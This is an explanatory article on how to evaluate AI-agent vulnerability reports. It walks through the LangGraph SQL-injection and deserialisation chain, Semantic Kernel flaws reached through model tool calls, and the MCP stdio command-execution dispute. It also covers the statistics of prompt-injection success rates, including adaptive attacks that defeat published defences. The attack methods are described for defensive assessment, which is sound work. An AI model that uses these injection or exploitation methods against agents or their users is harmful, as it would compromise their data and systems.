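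Other people can reproduce a result most easily if the researcher shares the whole setup. Microsoft packaged the vulnerable hotel-finding agent from its Semantic Kernel research as a security puzzle that anyone can download and attack on their own machine.

### How little harm is enough

A demonstration has to show that an attacker can cross the boundary, but not what the attacker would do next. Microsoft's researchers opened a calculator, and writing a one-word file to a temporary folder would have been equally good evidence. Once an outsider can choose which command the agent's process runs, readers can infer that the outsider could have chosen a more harmful one.

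To demonstrate a data leak, the researcher can create two accounts, save a nonsense phrase in one and retrieve it from the other. The retrieved phrase almost certainly came from the first account, and the test involves nobody else's data. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from a long-established centre for coordinating disclosure, recommends testing only on one's own accounts or with the account holder's permission.

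CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* tells researchers to use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm the flaw, and not to take data or set up lasting access. The US government's registry for .gov domains has the same rule in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*. The US Department of Justice suggests that organisations whose systems hold sensitive information let researchers view it only as far as needed to identify a vulnerability, and forbid them to keep it.

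The harmless effect still has to occur on the other side of the boundary. To demonstrate Semantic Kernel's file-download flaw, a researcher could place a plain text file in the Windows Startup folder of her own test machine. She would not need to plant a program, because Windows is known to run programs from that folder when the user signs in.

### How the LangGraph chain works

LangGraph comes from the makers of LangChain and is designed for agents that need to remember what they have done. A component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state to a database after each step. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, a June post for the security company Check Point, described two flaws that together let an attacker run commands on the server:

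1. An application lets its users search an agent's history and passes their search to LangGraph's `get_state_history()` function. The search includes a filter made of keys and values, such as the key `source` with the value `input`.
2. The checkpointer for SQLite, a small database, handles the values safely but pastes the keys straight into its SQL query. An attacker can therefore write a key that changes the query. This is CVE-2025-67644.
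3. He uses the altered query to add a row of his own to the results. The row was never in the database, because its entire contents are in the query.
4. LangGraph treats the row as a saved checkpoint and deserialises it, turning the stored bytes back into Python objects. While doing so it would import whatever Python module the bytes named and call a function from it. This is CVE-2026-28277.
5. The attacker names a function that runs shell commands, and supplies the command.

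When an attacker sends a request to a web application that doesn't use a language model, ordinary code processes it. The same request should have the same effect each time under the same conditions, so one successful run is good evidence.

Each flaw looks less serious by itself. GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) demonstrates the injection with a direct library call that returns every saved checkpoint. It acknowledges that users who can choose filter keys may already be allowed to query that database, in which case they might gain no new privileges. The full chain does give them a new privilege, because permission to search an agent's history does not include permission to run commands on its server.

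According to the maintainers' advisory on the other flaw, GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), an attacker must already be able to modify stored checkpoints to exploit it. The advisory calls the flaw a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue" and states that LangGraph knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments. Porat's attacker injects the row into the query results without modifying anything in storage. The advisory appeared twelve weeks after the SQL fix, which Porat says breaks the chain, so its statement may have been true of up-to-date servers, but it was too reassuring for anyone who had not installed that fix.

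Of the seven parts, Porat's post is strong on versions and on what the attacker needs. His example of a harmless effect is a command that writes a word to a temporary file. He doesn't describe a control run, but this matters little when readers can follow each step in the code. Other researchers independently discovered both flaws, which is good evidence that they are real, although the post doesn't credit anyone else with combining them.

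### The conditions that make the claim true

The accurate claim is long. Someone who can choose the filter keys in a self-hosted LangGraph application that uses the SQLite checkpointer can run commands on its server, if the application has `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` before 3.0.1 and `langgraph` before 1.0.10. Shorter versions are easier to remember, but they are false:

| Shortened claim | Why it is false |
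|---|---|
| Attackers can take over any LangGraph application | It includes applications on LangChain's managed service, where the attack doesn't work |
| Attackers can take over any self-hosted LangGraph application | It includes applications that use PostgreSQL, another database, whose checkpointer is not vulnerable to this chain |
| Attackers can take over any self-hosted application that uses the SQLite checkpointer | Many applications may never let users search the history, or may let them supply only filter values |
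| Attackers can take over any such application that lets users choose filter keys | It includes applications that have installed the SQLite fix |

Who can carry out the attack also depends on the installation. According to Check Point, self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so anyone on the internet could attack it if the operator hasn't restricted access. If the operator requires a login, the attacker needs an account.

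Customers of the managed service, LangSmith Deployment, were safe because their requests couldn't reach the faulty code. According to GitHub's SQL injection advisory, they cannot choose their own checkpointer, and Porat adds that the service runs on PostgreSQL. Porat also found that both the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers put some values that should have been whole numbers, such as result limits, directly into queries. LangChain fixed this too, but declined to call the SQLite limit problem a vulnerability because a developer would have to pass unchecked, untrusted text to a function that expects a number.

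Check Point's own summary describes the chain as exploitable with "the SQLite or Redis checkpointer", and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the sentence, but the published evidence does not show that an attacker can take over a server that uses Redis. The Redis flaw, CVE-2026-27022, is in a JavaScript package, while the deserialisation flaw is in LangGraph's Python code. GitHub's Redis advisory describes an attacker reading other users' conversations, and Porat's post doesn't show how an attacker could use that access to run commands. A leak between customers is still serious, and the Redis flaw is in one respect easier to exploit than the SQLite flaw, because the attacker only needs to control filter values.

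Version numbers need the same care. The Hacker News lists the Redis package as affected before 1.0.1, but GitHub's advisory lists 1.0.2 as the first fixed version, so someone running 1.0.1 could wrongly think they were safe. For the deserialisation flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*, the entry in the public CVE database, states that no patch is known, but the maintainers' advisory lists 1.0.10 as fixed.

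LangGraph 1.0.10, the fixed version, introduced a strict mode that rebuilds only approved types of object, but operators have to turn it on. By default, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type and rebuilds the object anyway. A researcher who fed a hostile checkpoint directly to this version might therefore see the same effect as before the fix, and would need to report which mode she had used.

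Porat also considered checkpoints stored as JSON, a common text format, and wrote that LangGraph's handling of them did not lead to code execution. Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) listed a flaw in the same part of LangGraph through which a modified JSON checkpoint could lead to code execution. A successful exploit is strong evidence that an attack is possible, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the attack is impossible.

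### When a model carries the attack

In Semantic Kernel, the attacker's text has to pass through a language model before it reaches the vulnerable code. *When prompts become shells*, Microsoft's post on the two flaws, shows the Python function that `eval` runs when a user asks the hotel agent for hotels in Paris: `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. If the city name contains a quotation mark, Python can treat it as the end of the name and parse what follows as code.

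That flaw is CVE-2026-26030. Besides checking for forbidden names, the framework rejected anything that was not a single function of this kind and removed Python's built-in functions before running the code. The researchers kept their attack inside a valid function, used names missing from the list, and reached the operating system through Python's internal types, which needed no built-ins. Microsoft's fix permits only a short list of safe operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, instead of trying to list every dangerous one.

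A report about this flaw can claim that the host will run an attacker's command if the search function receives a particular city name. It can separately claim that an attacker can get the model to supply that name.

The researcher can test the code by calling the search function directly with the hostile name. On a vulnerable version, the result will be the same each time, whichever model the agent uses. Because this test bypasses the model, it doesn't show how the model would behave, which is much less certain. The model might refuse, choose another tool or tidy up the punctuation that the attack depends on, as the test agent in Sun and colleagues' study of MCP servers kept doing.

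Microsoft's researchers tested both claims using a model running on their own machine. Their prompt explicitly told the model to search with the malicious argument, as an attacker could if they were able to chat with somebody else's hotel agent. Hiding the instruction in a hotel's description would be harder, and the post reports no test of this. It lists the ability to inject a prompt as a condition of the attack. The post gives no success rate, so it shows that a model can pass the argument along but not how often this happens.

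A direct call is nevertheless the better test of a repair. If a developer switches to a more cautious model and the malicious prompt stops working, the vulnerable code is still there, and another wording might get through. If the hostile city name has no effect when passed directly to the function, the developer knows that the repair blocks this particular attack whatever the model does. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool argument that the model can influence as if the attacker had written it. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix, but it is based on an assumption about the model's behavior, not a measurement of it.

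The file-download flaw, CVE-2026-25592, needs a different test because `DownloadFileAsync` is meant to save a file to whatever location on the host a programmer gives it. The mistake was offering the function to the model. The researcher would therefore check whether it appears in the list of tools that the framework sends to the model. She could then submit a tool request in the form a model would use. A vulnerable version should write the file, and a fixed version should reject the request.

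Microsoft found a similar problem in the opposite direction. The upload function could read any file on the host, including passwords and keys, and copy it into the isolated cloud environment. As a temporary defence for people who cannot upgrade, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) suggests checking the file location in every upload and download request against an approved list. This check works even if the attacker fully controls the model's requests.

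If the researcher has tested only the search tool's function, she should write that the tool runs code in its city argument and that the model chooses this argument. To write that a malicious hotel listing can take over the server, she also has to show a model reading the listing and making the call.

### Should maintainers demand a full exploit?

A maintainer can run a working exploit and see the result, which is much quicker than judging an argument about code she may not have read for years. A working exploit is also hard to produce for a function that doesn't exist, so requiring one would stop fabricated reports like those that reached curl. OpenClaw says it wants reproduction steps and demonstrated impact because of the volume of AI-generated scanner findings, and it puts reports without them lower in the queue. CPO Magazine describes guidelines that advise organisations to state in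 advance what proof of concept they want, so researchers do not have to guess.

The drawback of requiring a working exploit is that it partly tests the reporter's skill. Anyone who read Semantic Kernel's search code could see that it inserted text from the model into a Python expression, but getting past the defences took detailed knowledge of Python. If a maintainer had closed a report because the reporter lacked that knowledge and could not supply an exploit, the flaw would have stayed open to a more capable attacker. Without a bypass, the flaw would not have been a confirmed vulnerability, but it would still have been worth fixing.

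Testing an exploit on a live service may damage the service or expose other people's data to the researcher, and publishing the exploit saves attackers work. The discoverers of the React flaw initially shared no sure way to tell whether a website was vulnerable. They advised people to patch when in doubt, which made sense because an unnecessary upgrade usually does much less harm than a break-in.

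Building a complete attack takes time, during which users remain exposed. Porat reported all three LangGraph flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain released the SQL injection fix three weeks later, but didn't release the deserialisation change until 5 March. The first fix was enough to break the attack chain, and its advisory demonstrated the flaw with only a direct call in which a search returned records it should have excluded. If LangChain had insisted on seeing a command run on a server before fixing the query, it would have gained little and its users would have waited longer.

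Reviewers can reasonably demand a working exploit when reading the code cannot show whether an attack would succeed, for example because a filter might block it or because it depends on how a model responds. When the code lacks an ordinary security check, less evidence is often enough.

### When less evidence is enough

A failing test is enough when the product breaks a rule that can be stated precisely. For the Redis flaw, a test could save one conversation for each of two accounts, search from the first with a hostile filter, and fail if the second account's conversation comes back. For the file-download flaw, a test could fail if the download function appears among the model's tools. Neither test needs a language model or a harmful command. Maintainers can run both before each release to check whether a later change reintroduces either flaw.

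Tracing a value through the code can be enough if ordinary code handles every step, the attacker supplies the value directly, and nothing checks it on the way. LangGraph's SQL injection meets this standard. Porat quotes the lines that carry a filter key from the history function into the query, and they show that nothing removes the dangerous characters. The reporter still has to show that real applications let outsiders choose the key. Tracing would not have confirmed Semantic Kernel's search flaw, because the code had several defences and it took an actual attack to show that they failed.

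A supplier's confirmation can also replace a public exploit. Microsoft released the fix for the search flaw on 10 February 2026. Nine days later, the CVE Program published a record that linked to Microsoft's confirmation, named the affected versions and advised against using the in-memory store in production. Microsoft did not publish the attack until 7 May, eleven weeks after the record. During those weeks, operators had no public demonstration from Microsoft to run, but they knew the flaw was real and which version removed it.

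A supplier usually has good reason to judge correctly whether its own code is at fault, since admitting a flaw is embarrassing and fixing it takes work. It has less reason to look for other flaws that an attacker could combine with the reported one. An operator who relied on LangGraph's deserialisation advisory would have learned which version to install, but could have delayed the upgrade, believing that an attacker first had to break into the database.

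## How many trials a prompt injection claim needs

An attack that needs a language model to follow a planted instruction is less predictable than one that runs entirely in ordinary code. A researcher might email the hypothetical mail agent and receive the user's bank statement, then send the same email an hour later and receive nothing. Her first result shows that the attack can work, but she has to repeat it and count the successes to claim anything about how often it works.

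### Why the same email works and then fails

A language model produces its reply in small pieces. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, and the software running the model usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The same input can therefore lead to a call to the sending tool in one run and an ordinary summary in the next.

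The input often differs between trials too. The inbox may contain more mail than it did an hour ago, or the user may word her request differently. The developer may have added a tool or turned on a filter. The vendor may also have replaced the model without changing the product's name, and the researcher may be unable to tell.

The effects of settings can be hard to predict. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a model) includes results for the older Opus 4.8 with and without "thinking", which is reasoning before it answers. Thinking cut the share of successful attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tests, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser tests. A researcher who measured only one of these combinations would have no basis for guessing the others.

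### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of attempts that achieved a stated effect divided by the number made under stated conditions. Both numbers depend on choices that can change the rate severalfold.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants attacked 13 models by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages that agents read. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) were judged successful. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted only 67,634, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 3.2% rate is based on all attempts, so a success that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

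The reported success rate also depends on how success is defined. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. An agent that sends a bank statement to a stranger has violated a security boundary even if it then tells the user, so the 16% is closer to the relevant figure for a vulnerability report.

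Some studies measure success per goal instead of per attempt, counting a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The original experimenters had generated one response to each final prompt for the weaker method, but 392 for the stronger one, letting a scoring model pick the most promising. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so repetition alone could explain much of the gap.

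To see how far repetition goes, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and prompts with one response each, and 88% for its best jailbreak. (The two teams used different judging systems, so the comparison is rough.)

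### What "at least 50% of the time" means

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't specify how many trials a reporter must run. It also doesn't specify whether success in half of those trials is enough, or whether the reporter must show that the underlying success rate is at least 50%.

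Suppose the researcher sends her email ten times and the agent forwards the statement five times. The observed rate is 50%, but the 95% exact confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so ten trials aren't enough to rule out any rate in that range. If the true rate were 19%, five or more successes in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time. Five or fewer would be equally unlikely if the true rate were 81%.

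To show that the true rate is above 50%, she can ask how surprising her result would be if it were exactly 50%. In 20 trials, she would get 14 or more successes 5.8% of the time and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. By the usual one-sided 5% standard, she therefore needs 15. Other numbers of trials give these requirements:

| Trials | Successes for an observed rate of 50% | Successes needed to reject a true rate of 50% or less |
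|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 50 | 25 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 | 59 |

Neither column is an ideal rule for a bounty. Under the looser reading, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of at least five successes in ten trials. If the researcher can run five sets of ten and submit only the best, that chance rises to 90%. The stricter reading excludes some attacks that qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 70% has only a 42% chance of reaching 15 successes in 20 trials.

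The looser reading is more practical if OpenAI reruns the attack, because the company's own trials are a new sample that the reporter couldn't have selected. The reporter can help by giving all her trials as counts. Five successes in ten trials and 50 in 100 are both 50%, but the larger sample narrows the confidence interval to between 40% and 60%.

### When nothing gets through

A run of failed injection attempts can put an upper limit on the success rate but can't show that it is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n. When p is 5%, that chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 failures in a row show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. At the same confidence level, ten failures only show that the rate is below 26%, and it takes 299 to show that it is below 1%. For larger samples, the upper limit is roughly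 3 divided by the number of attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a broad claim from a test in which no attack succeeded. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Its strongest safeguards were on, including probes that flag suspicious tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios of the same kind.

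Ten attempts in one scenario use the same page and the same task, so they provide much less information than ten different scenarios would. The 1,290 attempts therefore don't justify a bound of 0.23%. The headline result also leaves out how much the safeguards contributed. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios with thinking on and in 15 with it off.

A 0% success rate also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

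### What repeated attempts do for an attacker

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can keep trying. If each try independently works with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1−(1−p)^k. An attack that works 2% of the time would then have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Published tests that report several attempts generally show a slower rise. The earliest in the table below is from January 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks, such as running a downloaded script or emailing a login code to a stranger, each attempted 25 times. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus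 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and the last two rows are from Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

| Model tested | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
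| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Only the last two share a benchmark, and even there Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

The shortfall probably arises because the one-attempt figure is an average over scenarios that differ a great deal. If an attack works 4% of the time against half of all mail agents and never against the rest, the average is 2%. After 100 tries per agent, the attacker has broken into about 49% of all the agents, compared with 87% if every agent had the same 2% rate. For any given average, variation between targets can only lower the share that an attacker reaches in k tries.

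Anthropic's results for Opus 5 operating a graphical interface are an extreme case. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15. Every success was in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If the average rate had applied to every scenario, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of them. The average would understate the risk to an operator whose agent resembled that one scenario, while other operators might have nothing to fear from this particular attacker.

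Trials also aren't independent when earlier attempts change the odds of later ones. An attacker who sees the agent's replies can improve his wording with each try. His failed emails may alert the user or get his account blocked, and if they stay in the inbox, the model may read them alongside the next one. A researcher who wants independent trials should restore the same inbox and clear the agent's memory before each run.

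An attacker who doesn't care which user he reaches can ignore the formula. If he emails 10,000 people once each and the attack works on 2% of them on average, he can expect 200 successes whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A bound from 59 failed attacks, or from 5,900, applies only to the attacks tried. CAISI tested how much this matters using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces with tools such as email and calendars. The strongest existing attack hijacked the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in one simulated office. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on tasks from that office that they hadn't used while writing, so the rise can't come from tailoring the wording to the test tasks.

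Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. In one of their methods, a language model writes a planted instruction, the researchers run it against the defended agent, and a second model scores the result from 1 to 10. The first model then revises the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries per scenario. These are some of the results on AgentDojo:

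| Target | Fixed attack template | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |

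The two success columns aren't directly comparable because the search column counts a scenario if any of up to 800 queries worked. Some of the increase may therefore come from repetition rather than adaptation. Running the fixed template 800 times would help separate these effects. The medians also leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, which makes the attacks look quicker than they were.

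The results are still strong evidence against trusting a low score on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, which overlapped with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while each had at least one successful human attacker. So in about nine scenarios, a human attacker succeeded where up to 800 automated queries had failed. Treating 800 such failures as ordinary trials would have put the success rate below 0.4%.

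The source of the test attacks also matters. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 winning attacks from Gray Swan's competition on all 13 models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from a weak model are therefore likely to make a robust model look secure, whatever its own weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because attackers keep tailoring their techniques to particular targets, as real adversaries do.

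Competitions can overstate the danger too. Gray Swan's participants saw the agent's whole conversation before writing the attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. A stranger emailing the mail agent would usually have to guess both.

### Is 50% a sensible threshold?

A vendor that receives many reports can't test every reported attack hundreds of times. If an attack works at least half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has at least about a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it works only 2% of the time, she has about a 10% chance, and after five failures she might reasonably conclude that the reporter made it up.

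A reliable attack also makes a fix easier to check. If an attack worked half the time and the fix had no effect, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. If the attack worked only 2% of the time, the vendor would need 172 failures in a row for equally strong evidence that the fix had an effect.

The threshold may exclude fewer attacks than the low rates in competitions suggest, because those rates include every poor attack that participants tried. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. Wordings that work against these models are hard to find, but some of them are fairly reliable.

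A 50% threshold is a poor measure of risk, though. An email that steals a bank statement 5% of the time would fail the requirement, yet an attacker who sent it to 10,000 users of the agent could expect 500 statements. The threshold also does not account for what the attacker gains. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI warned that large-scale data theft should not be disregarded just because its success rate is low.

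A vendor could keep a 50% success rate as the normal requirement and accept lower rates when the harm is severe and the reporter supplies logs from a few hundred trials. Reviewers would then spend longer on a small number of reports, and the reporter would run most of the repeated trials. A report that misses the bounty's threshold can still describe a confirmed vulnerability, because an attack doesn't have to work half the time to cross a security boundary.

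### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts, so researchers often have a language model decide which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its mistakes. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected measured rate is:

TPR·α + FPR·(1−α)

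With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, a true attack success rate of 50% is measured as 46%, which is tolerable. But a true rate of 1% is measured as 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the apparent successes are false positives.

A comparison between two models can be wrong even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

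Counting a scenario as broken after a single success makes false positives more likely. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes and the attack never works, 100 attempts will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time. Researchers should therefore check the apparent success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did for all their attacks. In one of their automated runs, the attacking model learned to repeat a target word many times because this raised its score, although the repetition was not evidence about the defence.

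Researchers can often check an agent's actions with a short program instead of a model's judgment, for example by testing whether the sending tool received the attacker's address. Dziemian and colleagues checked for harmful actions this way, but they used a language model to judge whether the agent had hidden them. The model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on several criteria, and a reply had to score above 7 on all of them to count as concealment. They chose that cut-off based on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this one, so the concealment results depend partly on an untested setting.

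Automatic grading can also be wrong. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, AgentDojo's automatic checks sometimes failed, and human judges had to decide appeals. Appeals mainly catch successes wrongly marked as failures, because a participant who wins by mistake has no reason to appeal.

### The best prompt out of a hundred

Researchers rarely report the first prompt injection email they write. Suppose a researcher writes 100 versions, each with a true success rate of 10%, and tests each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one version succeeds four or more times. If she reports that version's score from those ten trials, she will claim a success rate of 40% or higher for an attack whose true rate is 10%.

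She can still use those trials to choose the email. To measure its success rate, she should fix the wording, decide how many more trials to run and count only those. Stopping as soon as the rate looks good would bring the problem back. The reruns by Dziemian and colleagues show the same effect in real data. Every attack in their set had succeeded once, but many failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model.

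A report of the chosen email should also state how many versions came before it, because that number indicates how much work another attacker would need to do to find a similar one. The number doesn't affect how dangerous the email itself is.

### Testing a claimed fix

Suppose the vendor says it has fixed the mail agent. The researcher sends the old email 20 times, and it fails every time. If the email had worked 12 times out of 20 before, she has strong evidence that something changed. If it had worked only twice, a result at least this favourable would occur about 24% of the time even if the vendor had done nothing.

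Even the strong result, 20 failed attacks with no successes, is consistent with a success rate of up to 14%. To claim a rate below 5%, the vendor needs 59 trials of this email with no successful attack. When a vendor compares the old and new versions, it should test them side by side with the same model, inbox and settings. Otherwise, the improvement may come from a model update, and the next update could reverse it.

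Small differences in success rate deserve little attention. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 operating a graphical interface without thinking, adding the probes appeared to raise the rate from 0.39% to 0.43%, but this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic described as indistinguishable from noise.

A larger difference can mislead if the attacks also changed. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and 23.8% against the same agent with PromptGuard, a classifier that screens for injections. The classifier is unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. Participants wrote their own attacks for each version, so differences in skill and effort are a more likely explanation. Sending the same emails to both versions would remove those differences.

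Once the reported email no longer works, testers should try to get around the fix, because a new filter may block little beyond the reported wording. They should know how the fix works and have enough attempts to learn from their failures. They should also check that the agent still does its job, since a defence can block useful work as well as attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard.

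Repeated trials are unnecessary if the vendor removes the sending tool or makes its code reject every address outside the user's contacts. The tester can check either repair by submitting the request directly instead of through the model, as with the Semantic Kernel flaws.

### What to report

Published results often leave out the number of attempts. In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic was the only one of four large developers to report how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

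A report of a prompt injection should include at least the following:

- **Effect:** what counted as a success, such as the bank statement arriving in the attacker's inbox, and who or what checked it. If a language model was the judge, give its error rates on a sample that people checked.
- **System:** the product version, exact model name and test dates, along with the temperature and thinking settings, the available tools and the active defences.
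- **Attack:** the full planted text and its location, the user's request, and what the attacker knew about the agent.
- **Counts:** successes and attempts for each scenario, with a confidence interval, and what the tester reset between runs.
- **Control:** the same number of runs without the planted instruction.
- **Selection:** how many versions of the attack the researcher tried first, and whether the reported trials came after she had chosen the final wording.
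- **Repetition:** for any claim about several attempts, how many the attacker had and whether he could revise the text between them.
- **Fix:** results for the same attack on the old and new versions, followed by the number of new attacks that testers tried and how much they knew about the repair.

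## Disputes over behaviour the vendor calls intended

A vendor can reliably reproduce a researcher's attack and still deny that its product has a vulnerability. Suppose a mail agent has a settings page where users add tools by entering the command that starts each one. A researcher enters a command that creates an empty file, and the file appears on the server. The vendor agrees that this happened but replies that the page is meant to start programs.

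Whether the test crossed a security boundary depends on who can open the page. If only the server's owner can open it, she has run a program on her own machine. If anyone who registers for an account can open it, strangers can run programs on her machine, and the vendor calling the page a feature doesn't mean she agreed to that.

In 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic had a dispute of this kind over the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

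### How the stdio transport starts a program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an application, called the client, to servers that offer it tools. Some servers communicate with the client over a network, while others run on the same computer and use a method called stdio. According to the draft MCP specification, a stdio client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output.

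In the official Python software development kit (SDK), developers give the client a command to run through an object named `StdioServerParameters`. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* shows the intended use beside a dangerous one. In the intended use, the developer writes `command="python"` and `args=["myapp.py"]`, and the SDK starts that program. In the dangerous one, the developer replaces both values with whatever a user of the application enters. Anyone who can enter those values can then run any command on the machine that hosts the application.

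The SDK runs the command even if it has nothing to do with MCP. It starts the program, tries to communicate with it, and returns an error if the program doesn't respond as an MCP server should, but by then a command to delete files has already deleted them.

### From the first report to the CVE records

OX's work began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the company was reviewing ways to attack AI software when it found a flaw, CVE-2025-65720, in the feature for adding a custom stdio server. OX did not publish until April 2026, but the year in the identifier suggests it was reserved in 2025.

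OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author promotes a rival product. The post quotes Anthropic's reply that running the command was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design was a secure default. Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend that developers use stdio adapters "with caution", but didn't change the code.

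OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and says Anthropic did not object. OX published the findings in April. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reported that Anthropic had declined to patch the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

Meanwhile, OX had been reporting the problem to projects that use MCP. It reached LangFlow, a tool for building agents, on 11 January, but LangFlow's maintainers didn't directly acknowledge the report until 18 March. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* has entries for 17 products, 12 of them with CVE identifiers. These are some of the named ones:

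| Product | What the attacker needs | Outcome listed by OX |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | The user opens a web page that the attacker controls | CVE-2025-65720; no fix listed |
| LangFlow | Network access to the server, which gives a login token to anyone | No identifier; all versions affected |
| Bisheng | An account, which anyone can register | CVE-2026-33224; patched |
| LiteLLM | An account | CVE-2026-30623; fixed in 1.83.7 |
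| Letta | An account | No identifier; live service patched |
| Windsurf | The user copies a prompt from the attacker's website | CVE-2026-30615; no fix listed |

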